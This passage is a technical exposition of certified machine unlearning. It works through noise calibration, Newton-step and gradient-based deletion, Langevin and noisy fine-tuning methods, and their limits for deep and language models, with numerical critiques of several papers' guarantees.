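They also object to certified unlearning because different datasets can lead to the same weights, so similar weights are poor evidence that a model has forgotten anything. This objection is sound when an inspector has only the finished model. It is weaker against an (ε, δ) guarantee, which depends on the training and unlearning procedures rather than on the similarity of two particular sets of weights. A model owner who relies on such a guarantee therefore needs training records to show a regulator, including q, σ, T and the privacy unit.

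## Calibrating noise for a single unlearning step

The simplest certified unlearning methods correct a trained model in one or a few steps, then add noise once. The correction moves the weights towards those that retraining without the forget set would produce. A proof bounds the remaining distance Δ between the corrected and retrained weights, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation proportional to Δ hides this difference, as the Gaussian mechanism hides a record's effect on an average.

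Noise is necessary even if the remaining distance is tiny. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a linear model in which every record has a feature that no other record shares. Training gives that feature a non-zero weight only if the record was in the data. A correction that leaves the weight at 0.0001 instead of 0 still reveals that the record was used in training.

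### The distance without a correction

The proofs depend on the curvature of the loss. A loss is λ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as (λ/2)‖w‖² in every direction. It then has a single minimum, and at distance x from that minimum its gradient has norm at least λx. Trainers usually obtain this property through L2 regularisation, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss.

Suppose that no record's gradient is longer than L. At the minimum, the average gradient over the n records is zero. Swapping one record for another changes that average by at most 2L/n, so the new minimum lies within

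2L/(λn)

of the old one. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use this bound for adding or deleting a record. With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the distance is at most 0.004. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical rule then gives noise of s ≈ 0.019 on each weight, and the exact condition gives 0.015. This much noise certifies the deletion of any one record without correcting the model at all. For deletions alone, Heinzler and colleagues prove a bound half as large, L/(λn).

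Weak regularisation makes the bound much worse. At λ = 0.0001, the distance rises to 0.4 and the classical noise to 1.9. A trainer who chooses λ for accuracy often ends up with a value this small.

### One Newton step

At the minimum, the gradients of all the records add up to zero. If the deleted record's gradient is g, the gradients of the others add up to −g. Newton's method treats the loss on the retained records as a parabola and jumps to its lowest point:

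new weights = w + H⁻¹g,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the retained records' total loss. Take the earlier model that averages 2, 4 and 9, with half the squared error as its loss. To delete the 9, g is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 2, so the step gives 5 − 2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. For squared error the parabola is exact, and Guo and colleagues point out that the step then needs no noise.

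For other losses, such as that of logistic regression, the second derivatives change as the weights move, and the step slightly misses the new minimum. If h limits how fast they change, Sekhari and colleagues prove that after the deletion of m records the error is at most

2hL²m²/(λ³n²).

With h = 0.25, which is valid for logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, the bound in the example is 0.0002 for one record, and the classical noise falls from 0.019 to about 0.001. But this bound grows with the square of m, while the distance without a correction grows only in proportion to m. For ten records, the bound with the Newton step is half of what it would be without the correction, and for 20 the step no longer helps. Deleting the records one at a time and recomputing the Hessian for each makes the total error grow only in proportion to m.

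Sekhari and colleagues add the noise after the step. Guo and colleagues use the older 2019 definition of unlearning, which requires randomness during training. They add a random term b·w to the training loss, where b is a vector of Gaussian noise. If a Newton step leaves a small gradient u, the new weights are the exact minimum of a loss with b − u in place of b. Hiding the error therefore only requires hiding a shift of u in b.

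The size of b sets a removal budget. Each deletion uses up some of it, and the owner retrains once the total exceeds the budget. In the example, the worst-case u for one record has length 0.2, so noise of standard deviation 10 in b covers only 11 deletions at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a bound from the actual data at each deletion. On handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst case, and oddly shaped digits used up far more of the budget than typical ones.

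In their largest test, a linear classifier sorted a million scene photographs using features from a network pre-trained on public images. It supported more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Preparing for deletions lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

The Newton step formula also assumes that the old weights are at the minimum. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) warn in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* that its certificate can become meaningless if training stopped too early. Sekhari and colleagues allow an error of order 1/n².

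The number of weights also matters, because the same noise on each weight does more harm in a larger model. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when a model has many weights, deleting even a single record takes at least two Newton steps to keep predictions accurate.

Building the Hessian takes about nd² operations, roughly as many as d gradient steps on the full dataset. The owner can build it during training, so only the inversion remains when a request arrives.

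### A short run of gradient steps

*Descent-to-Delete* avoids the Hessian by running ordinary gradient descent on the retained records, starting from the old weights. If the curvature of the loss lies between λ and β in every direction, each step multiplies the distance to the new minimum by at most (β − λ)/(β + λ). With β = 0.26, as in the logistic regression example, that factor is 0.926. By the paper's formula, 58 steps reduce the noise to s ≈ 0.0009, about the same as for the Newton step.

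Although unlearning starts near the minimum, it is less than three times as fast as retraining from a distance of 10, which needs about 160 steps to get equally close. The speedup is larger if the owner accepts more noise and takes fewer unlearning steps.

The method's main strength is that it can handle any number of requests. The owner saves the weights without noise, starts each update from them, and adds fresh noise only to the published copy. Each update shrinks the error left from earlier deletions as well as the new error, so the total error levels off and the noise never has to grow. The guarantee also covers requests that depend on earlier published models, but the owner has to keep the noiseless weights secret. Neel and colleagues also give a version that saves only the noisy weights, which needs more steps per request to undo the earlier noise.

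They also state that anyone who sees the models from before and after a deletion learns no more than a (2ε, 2δ) guarantee allows. This can't be true in general, because the gradient steps reduce the noise but not the effect of the deleted record on the old model. In the example, one record can move the minimum by up to 0.002. With noise of 0.0009, this gives a μ of about 2 for the old model alone, while ε = 1 requires a μ of at most 0.27.

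| Method | Conditions on the loss | What the owner keeps besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Newton step | linear model with L2 regularisation; limits on the gradients and on changes in the second derivative | the training data |
| Sekhari and colleagues, Newton step | strong convexity; limits on the gradients and on changes in the second derivatives | the Hessian, with d² entries |
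| *Descent-to-Delete* | strong convexity; limits on the gradients and on the largest curvature | the retained data and the noiseless weights |

The last two methods also work for convex losses without strong convexity if the trainer adds L2 regularisation. The regularisation makes the model less accurate, because training then minimises a different loss.

All three methods keep something besides the model, which is often unavoidable. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study procedures that use only the model and the forget set in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. Different datasets can produce the same model but need different answers after the same deletion. For example, the datasets {4, 5, 9} and {1, 5, 6} both have median 5. Deleting the 5 should give 6.5 for the first and 3.5 for the second, but the model and the deleted record are the same in both cases, so they can't determine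 which answer is right.

### Noise that depends on the retained data

The bound 2L/(λn) covers the worst dataset that could exist. Differential privacy requires this, but unlearning does not, because both models in its definition share the same retained records. Heinzler and colleagues therefore define the retain sensitivity of a set R as the farthest that the output before noise can move when up to m records join R. They prove that noise in proportion to this quantity is enough:

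1. In one run, the owner trains on R and the forget set together and then unlearns the forget set. In the other, the owner trains on R alone and makes an empty request.
2. Both runs end up knowing R, so both can compute the same noise level from it.
3. Before the noise, the two outputs differ by at most the retain sensitivity, because the definition covers every possible forget set of that size.
4. The published models therefore follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie at most that far apart, and the rule for Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ).

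The second step fails for differential privacy, which compares two complete datasets. Suppose an algorithm publishes the median of values between 0 and 100, with noise proportional to the retain sensitivity of its own dataset. For 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, the median is 0 and no added record can move it, so the algorithm adds no noise. Without one of the zeros, the median is still 0, but an added record could move it to 50, so the algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of about 240. Any published value other than 0 therefore proves that the fourth zero was missing. In unlearning, both runs would use the noise level for the five remaining values, so the noise level would reveal nothing about the deletion.

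The median also shows how much the idea can reduce the noise. Suppose 1,001 incomes lie between 0 and 1,000,000, the median is 40,000, and the values next to it are 39,900 and 40,150. One more record can move the median by at most 75, compared with 500,000 in the worst case over all datasets. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the classical rule then gives noise of about 360 instead of 2.4 million.

The same idea applies to regularised training, with λ_R, the smallest curvature of the loss on the retained records, in place of λ. Part of λ_R comes from the regularisation and the rest from the data. For squared error, the data's share is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, which measures how much the records vary in the direction where they vary least. Heinzler and colleagues report a value of 0.0251 for 10,000 handwritten digits compressed to 15 numbers each. With λ = 0.0001, this shrinks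 the distance bound for the uncorrected model by a factor of about 250. For digits compressed to 50 numbers, the eigenvalue is 0.0002 and the bound shrinks only by a factor of 3.

The gain is larger for the Newton step because its error bound scales as 1/λ³. If the retained data make the loss three times as curved as the regularisation alone guarantees, the step needs 1/27 as much noise.

They also measured test accuracy for logistic regression on the digits, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. With weak regularisation, noise set by the worst case reduced the models almost to guessing, for both the Newton step and *Descent-to-Delete*. Noise set by the retain sensitivity often brought them close to the accuracy of retraining. However, noise set by the retain sensitivity failed for squared error on the digits compressed to 50 numbers with weak regularisation, even after 1,000 gradient steps, because λ_R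 was close to zero. λ_R is also close to zero for the original images, so the experiments compress them first.

The main open problem, which Heinzler and colleagues leave to future work, is how to compute the retain sensitivity efficiently. For squared error, the owner only has to find one eigenvalue. For logistic regression, the curvature also depends on the weights, so a useful bound has to limit how large they can get. In the experiments with the Newton step, that limit came from the retrained model, and an owner who has that model doesn't need to unlearn anything. Those results show how little noise would be enough, but the method does not yet save any computation.

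The method also needs access to all the retained data, and it does not protect the privacy of those records, because the strength of the noise depends on them. An owner who has promised privacy to everyone in the dataset still needs noise calibrated to the worst case.

### Noise that depends on the deleted record

Records also differ in how much they affect the model, so Benarroch and colleagues set the noise separately for each request, based on the record's measured influence during training. They keep a running total for each record. At every step, they shrink the total by a factor c, then add the learning rate times the length of the record's gradient. The total shrinks because later steps on a strongly convex loss partly undo earlier differences. This method requires storing one number per record.

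If a record's gradient had length 0.1 throughout training, this total is at most 0.1/(λn), which is the bound for deletions with the record's own gradient length in place of L. In the example, this bound is 0.0002 instead of 0.002, so the record needs a tenth of the noise. After a deletion request, the owner runs a few more gradient steps on the retained data, with noise proportional to the total. On photographs of indoor scenes, with features from a fixed image network, the noise needed for the same ε and δ varied about tenfold between records.

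The certificate then depends on who requests deletion. An ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee for unlearning holds for every possible request, so an owner can publish it in advance. The per-record version compares two runs that both use the noise level chosen for the deleted record. But an owner who had trained without that record would have no reason to use that level. Heinzler and colleagues make the same objection to any noise level that depends on the forget set. If outsiders can tell how much noise the owner added, a high level suggests that someone unusual asked for deletion. Benarroch and colleagues calculate the privacy loss from this disclosure separately. Their certificate also does not directly cover a series of requests.

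The most unusual records still need the most noise, so this approach mainly helps with ordinary ones. An owner can promise everyone a worst-case limit and use the per-record figure to decide when retraining is worthwhile.

In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025), Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues apply the idea to models trained with noisy gradient descent. They calculate a privacy loss for each record from its gradient lengths during training. The number of further noisy steps needed to unlearn the record grows only with the logarithm of that loss, so each tenfold increase in the loss adds about the same number of steps. The losses also predicted which records were hard to unlearn in neural networks, even with fine-tuning that added no noise. These losses are useful for ranking requests, but Benarroch and colleagues note that random batches have so far prevented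 anyone from turning them into a numerical certificate for each record.

### Why the proofs do not reach deep networks

All the distance bounds above assume a convex loss. A neural network's loss has many minima, and deleting a record can change which one training reaches. Suppose a loss has two dips of almost equal depth, at w = −1 and w = 1, and the left one is deeper only because of a single record. Deleting that record moves the lowest point by 2, no matter how many other records there are. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported for this reason, and suggest that a proof might have to show that a deletion cannot push the model out of its current dip.

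The other conditions fail too. Training usually stops before a network reaches any minimum, so the Newton formula has no valid starting point. The curvature can be zero or negative, which makes a bound with λ in the denominator useless. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up about four million terabytes.

Unlearning only from the last layer avoids these problems. If a network trained on other data supplies the features, the final classifier is a linear model with a convex loss, and the methods above apply. But unlearning the last layer doesn't change the network that supplies the features. In the test on photographs of scenes, that network had been trained on a billion Instagram images, whose owners might also want them deleted.

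If the features must be learned from the private records, the trainer can use DP-SGD, and the ε of the features adds to the ε of the deletion. Guo and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1 for ten deletions. A fully private network classified 22.7% of the digits correctly, little better than guessing. A network with private features and a last layer that supported deletion reached 71.2%, because the last layer needed much less noise and could partly correct for the noisy features. Each deletion took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the network took an hour and a half.

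Extending certificates to all layers of a network requires different proofs. According to Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, most attempts still assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradients change gradually. Koloskova and colleagues' method drops that assumption by clipping and adding noise while fine-tuning the network on the retained data.

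## Removing records by noisy fine-tuning on the retained data

A one-step correction needs a formula for the parameters that retraining would have produced, and no such formula exists for a deep neural network. The model's owner can instead keep training on the retained records and add Gaussian noise at every step. These steps don't use the forget set, so they can't reveal more about it, and the noise gradually hides the forget set's influence on the model.

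The proofs compare this run with one that starts from a model trained without the forget set and takes the same noisy steps, and they bound how well anyone could tell the two resulting models apart.

### Langevin unlearning

*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the owner also trained the model with noise. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient on the full dataset, adds noise to every weight, and pulls the weights back into a ball of fixed radius if they have left it. After enough steps, the distribution of the weights settles into one that depends on the data but not on the starting point.

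The full dataset and the retained data lead to slightly different distributions. To unlearn, the owner continues the same noisy steps on the retained data, which moves the weights from the first distribution towards the second. Each step reduces the Rényi divergence between the unlearned and retrained models by a constant factor or better. For a strongly convex loss with curvature of at least λ and step size γ, K steps multiply the divergence of order α by about

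e^(−2γλK/α).

With γλ = 0.02 and α = 10, each step removes 0.4% of the remaining divergence, so dividing it by ten takes about 575 steps. Unlearning starts with an advantage over retraining because its initial divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the dataset size, while the initial divergence from a random starting point does not depend on n.

In tests with logistic regression, a model trained for 10,000 steps needed one fine-tuning step to delete one record at values of ε from 0.1 to 5, with accuracy similar to retraining. Deleting 100 records at once at ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining. The initial weights averaged 1,000, far from the solution, which may have made retraining look slower than necessary.

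The proof also covers neural networks if the loss is smooth, but the rate is then far too slow to use. It depends on a constant that grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the ball's radius to the noise per step. For a radius of 10 and noise of 1 on each weight, the bound requires more than 10¹⁷⁰ steps. Chien and colleagues therefore ran experiments only on logistic regression. Sepahvand and colleagues also show that if training stopped before the distribution settled, which is usual for neural networks, part of the bound does not shrink however long unlearning continues.

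### Many requests in a row

Under the usual definition, the model after the tenth request must resemble one retrained without any of the ten groups of records, so the work or the noise grows with every request. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) instead compare the model with a run in which only the latest group was never in the data and the earlier deletions were the same. With this definition, a fixed number of noisy steps per request is enough for strongly convex losses, and the noise has an upper limit that does not depend on the number of requests.

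The method was tested on a classifier for digits handwritten by 2,480 people. Each of 100 requests deleted all of one person's images (at most 134), with ε = 0.5.

| Method | Steps per request | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 200 | 88.3% (after the last request) |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 51 | 87.4% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 15 | 83.6% |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 5 | 81.0% |
| Private training, no update | 0 | 76.6% |

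In a separate test with single-record requests, the new method needed five steps per request and *Descent-to-Delete* needed about 340. The number of steps for Langevin unlearning rose by 474 with each request and exceeded the number for retraining after the third. The three methods reached similar accuracy, but the older two met the stricter definition.

The weaker definition is valid only if the requests are unrelated. To show this, Benarroch and colleagues planted a user with 16 copies of a wrongly labelled image. When they deleted all the copies in one request, certified at a μ of 0.30, they measured a μ of 0.15 with their attack. When they split the copies over eight requests, each certified at 0.30, they measured 0.91. An owner therefore has to treat all requests about one person as a single group.

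### Dropping the conditions on the loss

Koloskova and colleagues replaced the conditions on the loss with clipping, so their proof covers any network and any training method. Their main procedure works as follows:

1. Clip the trained model by shrinking its weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained records and clip it to length C₁.
3. Multiply the gradient by the step size γ, subtract it from the weights, and add noise of standard deviation s to every weight.
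4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T noisy steps, then continue with ordinary training on the retained data.

The software clips the batch gradient rather than each record's gradient because the retained records need no protection here. The ordinary training at the end uses only the noisy model and the retained data, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

The procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning for ε below 3 ln(1/δ) if

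s² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The distance between the two runs helps explain why the divergence shrinks with more steps. After clipping, the starting models are at most 2C₀ apart. Each gradient step can add at most 2γC₁ to this distance, since the two gradients may point in opposite directions. After T steps, the noise therefore has to mask a total distance of up to 2C₀ + 2γC₁T.

The proof splits this distance evenly over the T steps, so each step's noise hides a shift of (2C₀ + 2γC₁T)/T. Hiding a shift of a under noise s has μ = a/s, and the squares of μ add. T small shifts therefore have a total μ² only 1/T as large as one shift of the full distance. The resulting Rényi divergence is the same as for a single Gaussian release with

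μ = 2(C₀ + C₁γT)/(s√T).

Koloskova and colleagues also give a version that clips the weights to a length C₂ after every step and then adds noise. Each step multiplies δ by a constant factor while ε stays fixed. At ε = 1 and s = C₂ the factor is 0.51, so reaching δ = 10⁻⁵ takes 18 steps.

### The noise adds up

Suppose ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, C₀ = 10, C₁ = 1 and γ = 0.01. If the owner adds noise only once, to the clipped weights, it has to hide a distance of up to 20, and the classical rule gives s ≈ 97. With 1,000 steps, the formula above gives s ≈ 6.4 per step. This is the smallest value for any number of steps, because s falls until T reaches C₀/(γC₁), here 1,000, and then rises. Tighter accounting lowers the 97 to about 75 and the 6.4 to about 5.

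Fine-tuning adds less noise per step but more in total. Summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 1,000 steps each weight has noise of about 6.4 × √1,000 ≈ 204, twice as much as if the owner had added it once. In general, the expression for μ gives summed noise of s√T = 2(C₀ + C₁γT)/μ, while noise added once needs only 2C₀/μ.

Splitting the noise can therefore help only if the gradient steps in between repair some of the damage. In this example they can't repair much. Each step moves the whole weight vector by at most 0.01, so all 1,000 steps together move it by at most 10, while the noise moves each weight by about 200. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the gradients always move the weights by less than 14% of the noise on a single weight, whatever the settings of C₀, C₁, γ and T. Most of the repair has to come from the ordinary training afterwards.

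### What survives weight decay

Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction γλ at each step, where λ is now the strength of the decay. This shrinks the earlier noise, but also the original model. In one run on CIFAR-10, Koloskova and colleagues used C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, λ = 50 and s = 0.25 for 30 steps. Here γλ = 0.5, so each step halves the weights.

After 30 steps, the original weight vector has shrunk to a length of at most 20 × 0.5³⁰, or about 0.00000002, while the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The original model can also influence the result through the gradients, which depend on the current weights. Each gradient step adds a vector no longer than 0.1, and the later halvings limit the sum of these vectors to a length of 0.2, which is less than the noise on one weight. The appendix lists 11 steps for the same settings, which would leave the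 original vector with a length of about 0.01, still far below the noise.

Accuracy fell almost to zero during the noisy steps, then overtook that of retraining within about one epoch of ordinary training. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network still held useful information from its original training. That is unlikely, because the arithmetic shows that the network's weights were almost pure noise when ordinary training began.

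### Epochs saved against retraining

Their main experiments used a network with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the training data, and the target was ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many epochs each method needed on CIFAR-10 to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Gradient clipping | Weight clipping |
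|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning saved 20% to 50% of the epochs, with the smallest savings at the highest accuracy. All these accuracies are low for CIFAR-10.

The results for noise added once suggest that the original model contributed little to the savings. For most training lengths, that method clipped the weight vector to length 0.1 and then added noise of scale 0.97 to each weight. With 20,000 weights, the noise vector was more than 1,000 times as long as the clipped weight vector. Ordinary training from this start still needed up to 36% fewer epochs than retraining. Noise of this size was probably a better starting point than the initial weights used for retraining. Running the same procedure from an untrained network would test this.

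The noise levels listed for gradient clipping are also too low for the stated guarantee. With weight decay, the distance between the two runs settles at up to 2C₁/λ = 0.4 and the noise on each weight at 0.29. This gives μ ≈ 1.4, or ε of about 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵, as do the other settings listed for ε = 1. A true ε of 1 needs noise more than five times as strong. The method that adds noise once used the correct amount, so the comparison between the two methods favours gradient clipping. The settings labelled ε = 0.1 correspond to an ε of about 2, and accuracy was clearly worse there.

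The listed settings for weight clipping have a similar problem. Several use s = C₂ for six steps, which by the theorem gives a δ of about 0.02, unless the code added initial noise that the tables omit.

Koloskova and colleagues also fine-tuned only a small three-layer network on top of a frozen image model pretrained on public photographs. The frozen part was not trained on the forget set, so the certificate for the small network covers the whole model. On CIFAR-100, noisy fine-tuning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, 6% fewer than the 34 needed for retraining. On CIFAR-10, it reached 85% in nine epochs, about 10% faster than retraining.

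DP-SGD never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 within 50 epochs, even with a smaller forget set and a much weaker target of ε = 50. DP-SGD is a poor baseline here because its guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records.

### Why a worst-case certificate cannot save much work

Dolgova and Stich (2026) give a general argument in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* that such savings cannot be large. The certificate holds for any two starting models within the clipping length, even if one of them is untrained. So if unlearning from the trained model usually reaches a good accuracy in a given number of steps, the same steps from an untrained model must usually reach it too.

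If a run starting from the trained model misses a target accuracy with probability p, a run starting from the untrained model misses it with probability at most e^ε·p + 2δ. At ε = 1 and negligible δ, a 1% miss rate for the first run corresponds to at most about 2.7% for the second. The noisy procedure would then train from scratch in as many steps as unlearning takes, so a well-tuned retraining run should need no more steps.

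The argument requires a small ε and a number of steps that doesn't depend on the model. At ε = 7, the factor e^ε is about 1,100 and the bound is almost vacuous. The argument also doesn't apply to methods for convex losses, such as Langevin unlearning, because their certificates use the fact that the trained and retrained models are already close. For a neural network, the owner would need evidence that these two models are close.

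Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case distance 2C₀ with a measured one. They train ten pairs of models with the same initial weights, random seeds and batch order, but leave 10% of the records or a whole class out of the training data for one model in each pair. They then set the noise using a conservative estimate of the distance between paired models, such as a high quantile. This can reduce the noise a lot, but the certificate holds only if the actual distance is below the estimate. If none of ten pairs exceeds a limit, the true chance of exceeding it could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, far above the certificate's δ = 10⁻⁵.

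### Adding noise to one subspace at a time

Noisy fine-tuning harms larger networks more because their noise vectors are longer. When Dolgova and Stich applied the standard method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 steps of ordinary training.

Their remedy divides the weight space into k orthogonal subspaces. The method takes a few noisy steps in one subspace while the rest of the model stays frozen, moves on to the next, and finishes with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. Each noisy step disturbs only 1/k of the directions, so the noise vector is shorter by a factor of √k. The method must cover every subspace because traces of the forget set may be anywhere in the weights.

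Each subspace gets 1/k of the privacy budget but also contains only about 1/k of the squared distance to hide, so s and the total noise stay the same. The benefit probably comes from gradient steps in later subspaces, which can adapt to the noise already in earlier ones.

The table shows test accuracy after the software removed every example of one class. The test images still include that class, so even a perfect model would score only about 90%.

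| Network | ε | Standard noisy fine-tuning | One subspace at a time | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million weights, handwritten digits | 75 | 14.2% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| 4.4 million weights, handwritten digits | 90 | 34.8% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 165,000 | not given | 83.4% | 86.1% |

For ViT-Tiny with a random 10% of the records removed, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% during the noisy steps at ε = 30, then recovered to about 89%. Varying the number of subspaces from 2 to 32 made little difference to the final accuracy.

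The method preserves accuracy better than the standard one, but none of these values of ε gives a meaningful guarantee. Even at ε = 30, the definition allows an outcome to be ten trillion times as likely with the deleted records as without them. Dolgova and Stich also ran a membership attack on ResNet-18, and it classified every deleted image as a non-member. This is weak evidence of unlearning, because several methods without any guarantee got the same score.

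Unlearning on ResNet-18 took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 minutes for retraining. The 0.85 minutes excludes the training runs that measured the distance. Ten pairs require 20 runs, or about 15 hours if each takes as long as retraining, so the method saves time only if the owner can reuse the measurement for many similar requests.

### Larger models and language models

The largest network in these experiments is ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and none of the experiments used a language model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) lists both certified algorithms and scaling to billions of parameters as ongoing work in language-model unlearning. Much of the existing work on language models instead tries to remove a topic, such as the Harry Potter books, using methods that have no proof. Sepahvand and colleagues note that several such heuristic methods later failed against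 stronger attacks.

Noisy fine-tuning looks hard to scale to a full language model. With one billion weights and the CIFAR-10 settings, the noise vector would have a norm of about 9,000, while the clipped weights have a norm of at most 20. Those settings give an ε of about 7, and ε = 1 would need several times as much noise.

A fine-tuned adapter is a more realistic target. If the forget set appeared only in the fine-tuning data, the owner can keep the original weights and unlearn only the adapter, as Koloskova and colleagues did with the small network on top of a frozen image model. The LoRA adapter that Noor and colleagues trained for Llama 3.2 1B has about 11 million parameters, 550 times as many as that 20,000-weight network, so the same noise per weight would give a noise vector about 23 times as long. But the owner can also delete the adapter and train a new one on the retained records,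 which unlearns the forget set exactly, without noise. Noisy fine-tuning would be worthwhile only if it took much less compute than retraining the adapter, and on CIFAR-100 it saved two epochs out of 34.
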